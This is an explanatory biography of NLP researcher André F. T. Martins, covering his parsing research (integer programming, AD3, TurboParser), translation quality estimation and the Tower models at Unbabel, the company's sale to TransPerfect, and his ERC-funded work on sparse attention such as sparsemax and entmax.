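# André F. T. Martins: career and research, from structured prediction to European language models

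## Education, Priberam and the doctorate on structured prediction, 2003–2015

André F. T. Martins is a Portuguese researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to analyse, translate or produce human language. Academia das Ciências de Lisboa's profile *André F. T. Martins* lists him as an associate professor at Instituto Superior Técnico (IST), the engineering school of the University of Lisbon, and a researcher at Instituto de Telecomunicações. He has also led AI research at the translation company Unbabel. He received a joint doctorate from IST and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2012. Before and after his doctorate, he worked at Priberam, a language technology company in Portugal that began as an IST spin-off. Much of his recent work concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions,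 translate or write. His earlier research was on how a program can predict an object whose parts constrain one another, such as the grammatical tree of a sentence.

### Camera angles and Portuguese search

Martins took a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering at IST, and his first publications were in computer vision. With Pedro Aguiar and Mário Figueiredo, who would later supervise his doctorate, he worked on recovering a video camera's orientation from its footage. Most methods of the time tracked points from one frame to the next, which is hard to do reliably on real video. *Navigating in Manhattan* (Martins, Aguiar and Figueiredo, 2003) avoided tracking by using the "Manhattan world" assumption, which James Coughlan and Alan Yuille had introduced for single images. It holds that many edges in streets and rooms run along three perpendicular directions. Parallel edges converge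 in the image on a vanishing point, and the three vanishing points determine the camera's orientation. For each pixel with a strong change in brightness, the method considers five explanations (an edge along one of the three directions, some other edge, or no edge at all). It then picks the camera angles that make the whole image most probable.

Twelve orientations normally produce the same three vanishing points, so the program only has to search one small region of angles. To narrow the search further, it assumes that the camera turns by at most 5 degrees between frames, and it estimates elevation and twist from the vertical edges before looking for the compass direction. Each frame of hand-held outdoor video took less than ten seconds to process on a 1.5 GHz Pentium IV. Martins and colleagues reported success on the vast majority of their sequences but gave no measured error. A journal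 version, *Orientation in Manhattan* (2005), developed the same ideas.

Meanwhile, he had gone into industry, first in computer vision at a company called Reverse Engineering and then in language technology at Priberam, according to CMU Portugal's *Internship* (2011). In 2004 he and his Priberam colleagues published a paper on a semantic search engine for Portuguese. From 2005 to 2007 the team entered its question answering system, which looks for answers rather than documents, in the Cross Language Evaluation Forum, a European evaluation campaign. Martins lists these papers in *Publications*, along with early work on comparing texts statistically, again with Aguiar and Figueiredo.

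### The joint doctorate

In 2007 Martins entered a new dual-degree programme in language technologies, which IST and Carnegie Mellon ran under the Carnegie Mellon Portugal Program with funding from the Portuguese Foundation for Science and Technology. He was its first student and first graduate, according to CMU Portugal's *Alumnus André Martins* (2015). He completed his doctorate on 11 May 2012, the fourth person in the wider Program to do so, according to CMU Portugal's *André Martins Gets a Dual Degree Ph.D. and is Hired by Priberam* (2012).

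The acknowledgments in the thesis, Martins's *The Geometry of Constrained Structured Prediction* (2012), give the clearest account of those years. Afonso Mendes of Priberam encouraged him to apply. He had four advisers: Figueiredo and Aguiar at IST, and Noah Smith and Eric Xing at Carnegie Mellon. Smith introduced him to parsing and Xing to structured prediction. The committee added Isabel Trancoso of IST, Carlos Guestrin of Carnegie Mellon and Michael Collins of Columbia University. Martins spent two years in Pittsburgh and what he calls a semester at Google Research in New York, where Slav Petrov was his host. (CMU Portugal gives the internship as three months in one notice and four in another.)

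### Why a sentence is hard to parse

Structured prediction means predicting an object whose parts constrain one another. In dependency parsing, for example, the parser finds each word's head, which is the word it grammatically depends on, so that the links form a tree. One word attaches to an artificial starting point, the root. In "dogs bark", the verb *bark* should attach to the root and its subject *dogs* to *bark*.

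A parser of the kind Martins worked on gives every possible link a score, which is a weighted sum of features such as the two words and their parts of speech. Training sets the weights, using sentences that people have already parsed. Suppose the scores are root→bark 6, root→dogs 4, bark→dogs 8 and dogs→bark 9. Each word has two possible heads, so there are four combinations.

| Head of *dogs* | Head of *bark* | Total score | Tree? |
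|---|---|---|---|
| bark | dogs | 17 | No, the two words form a cycle |
| bark | root | 14 | Yes |
| root | dogs | 13 | Yes |
| root | root | 10 | Yes |

Choosing the best head for each word separately scores 17 points but produces an invalid analysis, in which the two words depend on each other and neither connects to the root. The best valid tree is root→bark→dogs, which scores 14. To find it, the program has to reject the highest-scoring link, dogs→bark, because keeping that link would force "dogs" to attach to the root and give a lower total.

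A parser can check every possible tree for a two-word sentence, but a 20-word sentence has 21^19 of them, about 10^25. The classical Chu–Liu–Edmonds algorithm still finds the best tree quickly when each link's score is independent of the others. But independent scores model grammar poorly. Whether a verb should take a second object depends on whether it already has a first, so a good parser should also score pairs and triples of links. In languages with flexible word order, such as Czech, Dutch and German, links often cross, and linguists call such trees non-projective. Ryan McDonald and Giorgio Satta had shown in 2007 that finding the best non-projective tree becomes NP-hard once scores depend on more than single links, which means that no known algorithm solves every such problem in reasonable time.

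### Parsing as an integer linear programme

In *Concise Integer Linear Programming Formulations for Dependency Parsing*, Martins, Smith and Xing (2009) formulated parsing as an integer linear programme and used general-purpose optimisation software to solve it. Solving an integer linear programme means finding whole numbers that maximise a weighted sum while satisfying linear equations and inequalities. In their formulation, each possible link has a variable that equals 1 if the link is in the tree and 0 if not.

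For "dogs bark", *a* stands for root→bark, *b* for root→dogs, *c* for bark→dogs and *d* for dogs→bark. The program maximises 6*a* + 4*b* + 8*c* + 9*d*. Each word needs exactly one head, so *a* + *d* = 1 and *b* + *c* = 1, and the score simplifies to 17 − 3*a* − 4*b*. This is highest when *a* = *b* = 0, which makes each word the head of the other. The program therefore needs constraints that forbid such cycles. Sebastian Riedel and James Clarke had earlier used one constraint for every possible cycle, but the number of cycles grows exponentially with sentence length.

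The 2009 paper replaces the ban on cycles with a requirement that every word connect to the root, which it expresses as a flow. For a sentence of *n* words, *n* units leave the root and one stops at each word. A link can carry at most *n* times the value of its variable, so an absent link carries nothing. In the example, two units must leave the root through links that can carry 2*a* + 2*b* in total, so *a* + *b* must be at least 1. The maximum of 17 − 3*a* − 4*b* is then 14, at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which is the right tree. The number of variables and constraints grows only with the square of the sentence length.

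The program can model more complex grammatical patterns in the same way. To reward or penalise two links that share a head, it adds a variable for the pair and three inequalities that make the variable 1 exactly when both links are present. Similar variables and constraints cover chains from grandparent to grandchild, the number of dependents a word takes, and links that break projectivity. Training sets the weights of all these preferences.

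The new formulation offered a convenient way to approximate, though it did not remove the difficulty that McDonald and Satta had identified, because integer programmes are themselves NP-hard in general. If the variables may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear programme, which software can solve in polynomial time, but the answer may not be a tree. In a three-word sentence, for example, a link with the value 2/3 can carry two units, enough for a pair of words. One word of that pair can then take two-thirds of its head from the root and one-third from its partner, which makes no grammatical sense. Martins and colleagues repaired such answers by using the fractions as link scores in the Chu–Liu–Edmonds algorithm, which returns the nearest valid tree.

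The repair reduced accuracy very little. Across seven languages, the relaxed parser scored between 0.20 points below and 0.02 points above the exact one on the percentage of words that receive the correct head. It took 0.632 seconds per sentence on average. Modelling groups of links made a larger difference, as the full model scored between 0.8 points (Portuguese) and 2.0 points (Dutch) higher than a parser that scores links singly. It also beat a strong parser by McDonald and Fernando Pereira in every language, though by only 0.02 points in Portuguese. Martins and others had built a combination of two parsers the year before. The full model scored higher than that combination in three languages and lower in three, but was simpler because it needed only one system.

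### AD3 and TurboParser

General-purpose solvers don't exploit tree structure, and they slow down as the groups of links grow. Martins next developed an algorithm that uses the structure of the problem. Martins, Aguiar and colleagues (2012) described the full method in *Alternating Directions Dual Decomposition* and named it AD3. They had called earlier versions DD-ADMM.

The idea is to cut one hard problem into overlapping easy ones. One part might contain the whole tree but score links singly, while another looks only at the dependents of one word and scores them in sequence. Each part keeps its own copy of the links it shares with the others, and a combined answer makes sense only if the copies match. AD3 works in rounds:

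1. It solves every part separately, with a quadratic penalty for straying from the current shared answer.
2. It averages the copies of each link to get a new shared answer.
3. It adjusts the link's score within each part to push the copies together.

If the tree part gives the link bark→dogs the value 1 and another part gives it 0, the average is 0.5. With the step size of 0.05 that Martins later used for parsing, the algorithm lowers the link's score by 0.025 in the part that included it and raises it by 0.025 in the part that left it out. Then it solves both parts again.

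Older decomposition methods used the same rounds without the penalty, and they were slow to reach agreement when many parts overlapped. To come within ε of the best value, they need a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², while AD3 needs a number proportional to 1/ε, so ten times the precision takes AD3 ten times the rounds instead of a hundred. The drawback is that a quadratic term usually makes a problem harder to solve. Martins and colleagues addressed this with a procedure that builds the quadratic solution from a few ordinary ones, so AD3 can handle any part that has a fast existing algorithm.

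AD3 still solves a relaxation, so its answers can still be fractional. In his thesis, Martins calls this family of parsers "turbo parsers". They model a sentence as a network of interacting decisions that contains loops, and they ignore the loops' global effects when making predictions. Martins took the name from turbo codes, an error-correcting method in telecommunications that uses the same approximation. He also tested AD3 on protein design. The last part of the thesis covers learning methods that discard whole groups of features a model does not need. Martins returned to this interest in sparsity in 2016 with sparsemax, a function that can give some options a probability of exactly zero.

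The practical result was TurboParser, which is free software. *Turning on the Turbo* (Martins, Almeida and Smith, 2013) describes a version that scores groups of up to three links. On the standard English test, it assigned the right head to 93.07% of words and processed 735 tokens (words and punctuation marks) per second. The group's 2011 parser had reached 92.53% at 66 tokens per second, but that speed comes from the earlier publication, so part of the elevenfold gain is probably due to newer hardware. About 95% of the new parser's answers were whole trees that needed no repair. The 2013 experiments also covered all seven languages of the 2009 paper. The English row below uses a second dataset, which allows crossing links, and its 2009 scores come from the development portion of the data.

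| Language | 2009, single links | 2009, full model | 2013 TurboParser | 2013 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 89.80 | 91.18 | 91.48 | 650 |
| Dutch | 83.55 | 85.57 | 86.19 | 599 |
| English | 90.15 | 91.16 | 93.22 | 785 |
| Portuguese | 90.66 | 91.42 | 92.69 | 740 |
| Slovene | 83.93 | 85.61 | 86.01 | 366 |
| Swedish | 89.09 | 90.60 | 91.14 | 684 |
| Turkish | 75.16 | 76.34 | 76.90 | 793 |

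The gains after 2009 are mostly modest, and they cannot all be attributed to AD3 because the features changed along with the algorithm. AD3's clearer contribution was making complex models fast enough to use. In tests on 14 datasets, the 2013 parser had the best published scores for English, Czech, German and Dutch. Martins and colleagues called it "on par" with the best parsers for the other languages, which overstates its results for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, where it trailed by 1.5 to 1.9 points. A competing parser by Alexander Rush and Petrov was several times faster and slightly less accurate, but it could not produce crossing links.

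### What neural networks changed

Within a few years, neural networks had made this machinery much less necessary. A neural encoder processes the whole sentence and represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its context, so the score for a single link can depend on distant words. In 2016, Eliyahu Kiperwasser and Yoav Goldberg matched the best parsers of the day using such an encoder and single-link scores. Most researchers then stopped scoring larger groups of links because they believed encoders captured the same information implicitly.

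Fonseca and Martins (2020) returned to that belief and tested it in *Revisiting Higher-Order Dependency Parsers*. They compared neural parsers with and without scores for pairs of links on 19 collections of parsed sentences, using AD3 to find the trees. When the encoder included BERT, a language model from Google, the pair scores raised the share of correct heads in 12 collections and lowered it in seven. Most differences were a fraction of a point, and the largest loss was 1.3 points, on the small Hungarian set. The benefit was clearer for whole sentences. The share with every head correct rose from 53.2% to 54.4% with BERT, and from 49.1% to 51.1% without it. Accuracy also improved on long sentences and distant links. The pair scores slowed the parser with BERT from about 1,600 to 460 tokens per second.

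The belief was mostly right about average accuracy and somewhat wrong about complete trees. A user who needs entire analyses to be correct might still find the extra structure worthwhile. For most purposes, the encoder had improved parsing more than a decade of better search, and Fonseca and Martins's figures support this. In Portuguese, for instance, adding BERT to a single-link parser gained about one point, while adding pair scores gained half a point.

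### Honours and the return to Priberam

Martins's doctoral work won recognition early. The 2009 integer programming paper received a best paper award at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scientific society in the field. Martins won the IBM Scientific Award for 2011 for his work on turbo parsers, according to CMU Portugal's *André Martins Receives IBM Scientific Award 2011*. *IBM Scientific Prize handed over to Caroline Conti*, from the Lisbon university ISCTE-IUL, calls the prize "arguably the most prestigious" in Portuguese computer science, though the university was writing about its own winner. Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science gave the thesis an honourable mention in its dissertation award.

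Martins returned to Priberam in 2012 and led the creation of Priberam Labs, a research group meant to turn university research into products. He kept his ties to Instituto de Telecomunicações and continued to publish with Smith. He applied decomposition to document summarisation with Miguel Almeida, and extended turbo parsing from syntax to semantics with Mariana Almeida. The Lisbon Machine Learning School, which he had helped to found, continued, as did the fortnightly machine learning seminars he had organised at IST since 2009 with Priberam's sponsorship.

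By July 2015, shortly before Martins moved to Unbabel, many Portuguese researchers of his generation had left for better opportunities abroad. When CMU Portugal asked why he had stayed, he replied, "I like being in Portugal," and spoke of "a certain need to contribute" and a sense of mission. He admired how Carnegie Mellon and Google tied research to practical use, and he wanted IST to adopt some of those habits.

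## Unbabel and machine translation quality, 2015–2025

Martins joined Unbabel as head of research in 2015, according to Instituto Superior Técnico's *André Martins participates in the session "From a PhD to an ERC Grant"* (2025). The company, started in Lisbon two years earlier, sold businesses machine translation that people checked, much of it for customer support, where an agent and a customer may not share a language. Checking every message by hand is slow and uses up most of the money that automation saves, but an unchecked mistake can give a customer the wrong place or date. Unbabel therefore needed to identify bad translations before anyone had read them.

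Martins also worked in academia throughout. IST made him an invited professor in 2016, and by early 2023, when he won his second European Research Council grant, CMU Portugal described him as both an associate professor at IST and Unbabel's Vice President of AI Research. The two jobs overlapped heavily. Martins lists a series of competition entries from 2020 onwards under the joint name "IST-Unbabel", and several of his students and colleagues worked at both institutions.

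He also led MAIA (Multilingual AI Agent Assistants), a project that joined Unbabel, Carnegie Mellon and research institutes in Lisbon to build tools for customer service agents who write to people in other languages. Short replies in a conversation are hard to translate because their meaning often depends on the previous message. For example, translating "Is it ready?" into Portuguese requires knowing what "it" refers to, because that determines the gender of "ready". Martins, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon and others built tools that find the words in a text whose translation depends on earlier sentences. Their paper, *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2023), won a best resource award at ACL. It reported that systems designed to use context translated such words only marginally better than systems that translate each sentence alone.

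### How quality estimation works

Quality estimation means predicting how good a machine translation is without comparing it to a human reference translation. For example, if a machine translates "The parcel arrives on Tuesday" as "A encomenda chega na quinta-feira", the Portuguese is fluent but wrong, because *quinta-feira* means Thursday.

1. The program takes in the English sentence and the Portuguese one.
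2. It estimates how likely an editor is to change each Portuguese word, and labels the word OK or BAD.
3. It predicts a score for the whole sentence. In the early competitions this was the number of word edits divided by the length of the corrected translation.
4. The company compares the score with a cut-off and decides whether a person should review the text.

| | A | encomenda | chega | na | quinta-feira |
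|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | OK | OK | OK | OK | BAD |

An editor would replace *quinta-feira* with *terça-feira*, which is one edit in five words, so the correct score is 0.2. If the company reviews everything above 0.1, an editor will see this message if the prediction is accurate. If the program predicts 0.05, the message goes out uncorrected and the customer waits at home on Thursday instead of Tuesday. A lower cut-off would catch more such errors, but editors would also spend more time reading translations that needed no changes.

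The program learns from past corrections, in which each word of the machine translation is labeled OK if an editor kept it and BAD if the editor replaced or deleted it. A company that already employs editors can get this training data cheaply. The weakness is that all edits count equally. If the machine had written *no terça-feira* instead of *na terça-feira*, a minor error in grammatical gender, the score would also be 0.2.

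### Shared tasks and OpenKiwi

Teams compared their systems at WMT, an annual machine translation conference whose organisers give everyone the same data and score the predictions on a common test set. Most words in a machine translation are OK, so a program that labels every word OK can look accurate while finding no errors. WMT therefore calculated separate F1 scores for the OK and BAD labels and multiplied them, so a program that never predicted BAD got zero. The F1 score for a label combines the share of the program's uses of that label that are right with the share of the true cases it finds.

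Unbabel's two entries took the top two places in the 2016 English–German word-level task. The simpler entry, which scored 46.29%, was a linear model of the kind Martins had used for parsing, with grammatical features and scores for neighbouring labels as well as single ones. The other entry combined this model with three neural networks and scored 49.52%.

A year later, he and his colleagues raised the figure on the same test to 57.47% in *Pushing the Limits of Translation Quality Estimation* (2017). Two of the co-authors, Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt and Roman Grundkiewicz, had built an automatic post-editor, a program that corrects machine translations. A word that the post-editor changes is probably wrong, so the team gave its output to the quality estimator as an extra input. For whole sentences, the correlation between predicted and actual editing effort rose by 13.36 points to 65.56%. Both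 gains were very large for the field, though a system with that correlation still misjudges many individual sentences.

In 2019 Fábio Kepler, Martins and others at Unbabel released OpenKiwi, free software that reimplemented the systems that won the 2015–2018 competitions. It won the best demonstration paper award at that year's ACL. Unbabel built its 2019 WMT entries on OpenKiwi and added BERT and XLM, language models that other laboratories had trained on large amounts of text. These entries came first in the word, sentence and document tracks for every language pair. From then on, the field's progress came more from pretrained models than from hand-designed features, as it had in parsing.

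### COMET, CometKiwi and xCOMET

Unbabel's best-known metric is COMET, which predicts human ratings of a translation by comparing it with both its source and a human reference. TransPerfect (2025), which later bought Unbabel, credits the firm with developing COMET. Ricardo Rei, Craig Stewart, Ana Farinha and Alon Lavie published the original paper in 2020, while they were at Unbabel. Martins was not a co-author, but he co-wrote papers on many of COMET's successors.

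CometKiwi (2022) combined COMET's training framework with OpenKiwi's design and did not need a reference translation. A multilingual language model processes the source and translation together, then produces a sentence score and a label for each word. Rei, Martins and their colleagues entered it in WMT's 2022 quality estimation tasks and had the best results for almost all language pairs. In 2023, a larger version ranked first in every task, and its rank correlation with human judgements was up to 10 points higher than the 2022 model's.

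Researchers soon also used CometKiwi to choose training data for other models. The developers of the European language model EuroLLM discarded sentence pairs that scored below 0.7 (*EuroLLM-22B*, 2026). In *TowerVision*, Viveiros, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) used a threshold of 0.85 for translated image captions.

xCOMET, by Nuno Guerreiro, Rei, Martins and others (2024), marks each faulty stretch of a translation and classes the error as minor, major or critical, so an editor can see where the problems are, which a single score doesn't show. It learned from translations that trained annotators had marked in the same way. To calculate a score from these errors, it starts with 25 points, subtracts 1 for each minor error, 5 for each major error and 10 for each critical one, and divides the result by 25. A translation whose only error was a wrong weekday, classed as critical, would get 15/25,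 or 0.6, while one with only a minor gender error would get 24/25, or 0.96. xCOMET combines this figure with sentence scores that it predicts directly. It works with or without a reference translation, so it can also be used for quality estimation.

When developers use these scores to select what other models learn from, any bias in the scores spreads. In *Watching the Watchers* (2025), Emmanouil Zaranis, Giuseppe Attanasio, Sweta Agrawal and Martins tested metrics for gender bias. "The engineer finished the report" leaves the engineer's gender open, but a Portuguese translator normally has to choose between *o engenheiro* and *a engenheira*. The team compared scores for translations that differed only in gender. When the source gives no clue, both versions are equally correct and should score the same, but leading metrics scored the masculine versions higher than the feminine ones and penalised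 gender-neutral wording. In July 2025, Sardine Lab, the account of Martins's research group, shared a summary that called the preference consistent and undue. In another test, the surrounding text made the gender clear, but metrics that could use this context still scored the wrong form higher more often for women than for men.

Even a small gap in scores can matter when a filter uses a fixed cut-off. If the masculine version of a caption scores 0.86 and the feminine version 0.84, a filter set at 0.85 keeps only the masculine one. The overall harm depends on how many translations score near the cut-off. But the problem is harder to dismiss because the criticism comes from people who helped build the metrics, and their paper also found effects on data filtering and on systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations.

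### Tower and Tower+

By 2023 general-purpose language models could translate well without special training, which threatened companies that had built separate translation systems. Unbabel and its academic partners responded by adapting such a model. For *Tower*, Alves, Pombal and colleagues (2024) started with LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta trained mostly on English. They continued its training on multilingual text, then fine-tuned it on examples of translation and related tasks, such as correcting a draft.

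The first step in training Tower used ordinary text in ten languages and parallel text (sentences paired with their translations). The parallel text helped most when the model translated out of English, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). Tower consistently beat open alternatives on translation-related tasks and was competitive with GPT-4. Its successor, Tower v2, came first in 8 of 11 language pairs at WMT in 2024.

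Specialising in translation left Tower v2 barely able to hold a general conversation. It was also poor at following instructions such as "write dates as month, day, year", which translation customers often need. In *Tower+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tried to recover those abilities without losing translation quality. They released models with 2, 9 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. The smaller two started from Google's Gemma 2 and the largest from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

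Training had four stages:

- The model continued to learn from text covering 27 languages and dialects, about two-thirds of it monolingual and a third parallel. One per cent resembled instructions, to protect general skills.
- It learned from 1.3 million example answers, of which only 22% involved translation. The rest covered skills such as mathematics, code and answering questions.
- It learned to prefer better answers to worse ones, partly from corrections and choices by professional linguists.
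- It earned rewards when a program could verify its answer, for example by checking the format of a date.

The table compares the results with those of general models available at the time. Translation figures are xCOMET scores. The chat column gives each model's win rate, in percent, against Qwen 2.5 72B as judged by Llama 3.3, so Qwen's own score is 50. The last column gives the percentage of checkable instructions that each model followed.

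| Model | Translation, 7 major languages | Translation, all 24 language variants | Chat | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.69 | 85.21 | 61.19 | 85.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.41 | 85.19 | 67.00 | 89.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.74 | 79.48 | 13.15 | 92.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84.72 | 76.62 | 50.00 | 88.44 |
| Tower v2 70B | 86.40 | 83.74 | 4.01 | 51.22 |
| Tower+ 9B | 86.25 | 84.38 | 33.47 | 83.84 |
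| Tower+ 72B | 86.68 | 83.74 | 54.52 | 89.02 |

Tower+ 72B recovered most of what Tower v2 had lost. It matched GPT-4o in the seven major languages but trailed by about 1.5 points on the full set, so Rei and colleagues' conclusion that it was on par with the leading closed models doesn't hold there. The 9-billion-parameter model did better than the 72B model on the full set. Rei and colleagues attribute this to Qwen being weaker in smaller languages. They chose Qwen over Llama partly because Llama's licence was more restrictive.

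The translation scores should also be read with caution, because Rei, Guerreiro and Martins had helped to create xCOMET, and a related metric, COMET-22, had picked some of the preferred translations used in training. A model can learn to score higher on a metric without its translations improving as much for readers. The team guarded against this by checking those preferences with Google's MetricX and with Llama, and by reporting other measures alongside xCOMET.

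Their tests of each stage are more informative than the headline comparison. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the extra multilingual training added 3.3 points across all languages but only 0.77 in the seven major ones, and it made general chat worse. Preference training improved every measure. Training with verifiable rewards mainly raised the instruction score, and that gain disappeared when the team removed badly formed examples from the data. Rei and colleagues questioned whether the expensive first stage would remain worthwhile as general models became more multilingual.

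### The sale to TransPerfect

On 22 August 2025 TransPerfect, a much larger translation company based in New York, announced that it had bought Unbabel for an undisclosed sum. Vasco Pedro, Unbabel's co-founder and chief executive, told ECO News that day that the outcome was a success "without a doubt" (*US company TransPerfect acquires Unbabel*). Pedro had concluded in 2024 that people might no longer be needed in translation within two or three years. Unbabel was too small to reach enough customers before then, so it looked for a partner with a bigger sales force.

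Four weeks later, the Portuguese business newspaper ECO News gave a harsher account in *Sale of Unbabel for "relatively low value" resulted in "total loss" for many investors* (2025). It reported that turnover had fallen 45.6% to €8.541 million in the year to June 2025. Customers, especially in customer support, had left for cheaper AI translation with no human checking. A planned funding round then collapsed when an investor withdrew. Explorer Investments, whose funds had put in €4 million since 2023, told its clients that the sale price allowed no return to any investor, but ECO's sources said some investors had recovered part of their money.

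Pedro and the investors agree that the cause was the speed at which AI was replacing human work in translation, but they differ on how much choice Unbabel had. Pedro had said that the company was considering several buyers and that its liabilities were minor, but the failed funding round and a year of operating losses make the sale look closer to a rescue. The extent of the sale is also unclear, since Pedro described a total acquisition, whereas Baker Botts (2025), the buyer's law firm, referred to "key assets" and "select employees".

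The research team continued under TransPerfect. Pedro said that most staff, including researchers, would transfer, and TransPerfect's president told Slator (*TransPerfect buys Unbabel*, 2025) that there were no plans to change the existing open versions of Tower and COMET. A May 2026 job advertisement, TransPerfect's *Senior AI Research Scientist*, describes the company's AI research team in Lisbon as "formerly Unbabel AI Research".

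Martins appears to have moved to TransPerfect with Unbabel, at least at first. In October 2025, Viveiros and colleagues listed TransPerfect among his affiliations, alongside IST and Instituto de Telecomunicações, and noted that he had done the work while at Unbabel. The Academia das Ciências de Lisboa profile still calls him Unbabel's Vice President, but it was last edited in March 2025, before the sale. In March 2026, *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026), on a language model for European Portuguese, gave only his two academic affiliations. Researchers often leave out an employer that had no part in a project, so this doesn't show that he had left TransPerfect. His title there, and whether he still has a post, remain unclear.

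## Professor in Lisbon: ERC grants, sparse attention and uncertainty

While he ran research at Unbabel, Martins also built a university group in Lisbon, largely with money from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers. IST made him an invited professor in 2016, and a paper from February of that year lists both IST and Instituto de Telecomunicações as his affiliations. IST still called him an invited professor when it announced his talk in October 2017. He was an associate professor by about 2022, and in January 2023 IST placed him in the departments of electrical and computer engineering and of computer science. He was still on the faculty in June 2026, when the University of Lisbon gave him one of its 22 scientific awards, worth €6,500, according to IST's *Hugo Morais, André Martins and Francisco Alegria distinguished* (2026).

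### SARDINE

Martins's group, SARDINE ("Structure AwaRe moDelIng for Natural LanguagE"), started in 2018, when the first ERC money arrived, and belongs to both Instituto de Telecomunicações and IST. Postdoctoral researchers Vlad Niculae and Erick Fonseca joined that year, along with doctoral students Gonçalo Correia, Tsvetomila Mihaylova and Ben Peters. A team page from about 2022 on the SARDINE Lab website lists 16 people: Martins, two postdocs, nine doctoral students and four master's students. Some of the doctoral students had a second supervisor at Carnegie Mellon or the Technical University of Darmstadt.

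The same page lists the jobs former members held at the time. Niculae was an assistant professor at the University of Amsterdam and Zita Marinho was at DeepMind. Julia Kreutzer was at Google Research in Montreal and Telmo Pires at Apple. Several others had gone to Unbabel. The list includes interns and students whom Martins had supervised since 2013, so not all of them were part of SARDINE. Marcos Treviso, who defended his thesis on sparsity and interpretability in 2023, stayed in Lisbon as a postdoc.

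Martins told doctoral students in October 2025 to focus on the quality of their research and on what makes it distinctive, which he said was "more important than publishing as many [scientific papers] as you can", according to IST.

### Two European grants

In 2017, Martins won his first ERC award, a Starting Grant for the DeepSPIN project. It was worth €1.436 million, including €100,000 for Unbabel, according to a copy of EU project data on the site Opendata, web and dolomites. The project began in February 2018 and was due to end in January 2023, but its last reporting period ran until July 2023.

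With DeepSPIN, Martins sought to bring structured prediction, the subject of his thesis, into neural networks. He argued in the proposal that neural systems ignored the structure of language and chose each part of the output greedily, without considering later parts, so translations dropped words or mangled names. He proposed networks that would learn the best order in which to produce their output, form structures such as trees internally, and need fewer human labels.

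The final report, *Deep Learning for Structured Prediction in Natural Language Processing* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists five completed doctorates, four with the highest grade. It also lists OpenKiwi, the 2020 parsing study and methods for detecting hallucinations, which are translations unrelated to the source, among the project's results. The planning idea seems to have produced the least. The report mentions models that choose the easiest corrections to a translation first, but its closing list of advances omits them and mentions sparsity repeatedly.

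The second award, a Consolidator Grant of nearly €2 million, came on 31 January 2023 and was one of 321 in that round. It funds DECOLLAGE (2023–2028), which aims to give language models an estimate of their own quality, a memory they can update, and a shared way to represent text, speech and images. By January 2026 its outputs included Tower, xCOMET, a version of Tower that handles speech, and a method for understanding long videos, according to CORDIS's *DEep COgnition Learning for LAnguage GEneration*. Much of this continues Unbabel's translation work, while the research on sparsity and uncertainty is more specific to the university group.

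### Attention and sparsemax

Attention is the part of a neural network that sets how much weight each piece of the input gets. To represent *it* in the sentence "The parcel reached the office, but it was empty," the network compares *it* with the other words and gives each one a score. The network then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the lists of numbers that represent the words. In a simplified example that ignores the rest of the sentence, *parcel* might score 1.0, *office* 0.8 and *reached* 0.1.

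Softmax is the usual way to turn scores into weights. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Here the results are 2.72, 2.23 and 1.11, so the weights are about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. A power of *e* is never zero, so every word gets some weight, however irrelevant. In a long document, thousands of small weights can add up and dilute the important ones.

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a function that can give a word exactly zero. Ramón Astudillo was then a colleague at Unbabel. Their function treats the scores as a point **z** and looks for the nearest point **p** whose coordinates are all zero or more and add up to 1. Mathematicians call the set of all such points the probability simplex, so the definition is

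sparsemax(**z**) = the **p** in the simplex that minimises ‖**p** − **z**‖².

Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero, using the one threshold that makes the results add up to 1. If all three words kept some weight, the threshold would be (1.9 − 1)/3 = 0.3, which would leave *reached* at −0.2, so that word gets zero weight. For the other two, the threshold is (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4, which makes the three weights 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Their squared distance from the scores is 0.33, compared with about 0.50 for the softmax weights.

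The usual training loss fails when sparsemax produces a network's final answer. That loss takes the logarithm of the correct option's probability, which sparsemax can set to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Martins and Astudillo devised a loss that stays finite. If the three scores belonged to three possible labels, the new loss would be 1.06 if the third label was correct and 0.16 if the first was. The loss reaches zero once the correct label's score is at least 1 higher than every other score.

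The zeros also have a drawback in training. A small change to the score of a word below the threshold doesn't change the output, so the network can't learn from that example whether the word should have received attention. In a test where a network had to predict whether one sentence followed from another, sparsemax attention performed about as well as softmax and focused on fewer words. The early case for sparsemax therefore depended more on compactness and interpretability than on accuracy.

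In 2018, Niculae, Martins and others extended the idea from single options to whole structures. Their method, SparseMAP, can give weight to a few possible parse trees for a sentence and zero weight to all the others, which links sparsity to Martins's earlier work on parsing.

### From learned sparsity to AdaSplash

Peters, Niculae and Martins introduced a family of functions between softmax and sparsemax in 2019. The family, α-entmax, has an adjustable number α, and each weight is

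[(α − 1)*z* − τ]₊ raised to the power 1/(α − 1),

where τ is the threshold and the subscript + means that negative values become zero. Sparsemax is the case α = 2, and the result approaches softmax as α approaches 1. In the example, α = 1.5 reduces the weight of *reached* without removing it.

| | *parcel* | *office* | *reached* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (α → 1) | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| α = 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
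| Sparsemax (α = 2) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

The same year, Correia, Niculae and Martins introduced the adaptively sparse transformer, a network that learns α itself. Transformers, the standard design for language models, have many attention units, or heads, working in parallel. In this version each head learns its own α, so one can concentrate on a few words while another spreads its weight over many. It translated about as accurately as an ordinary transformer.

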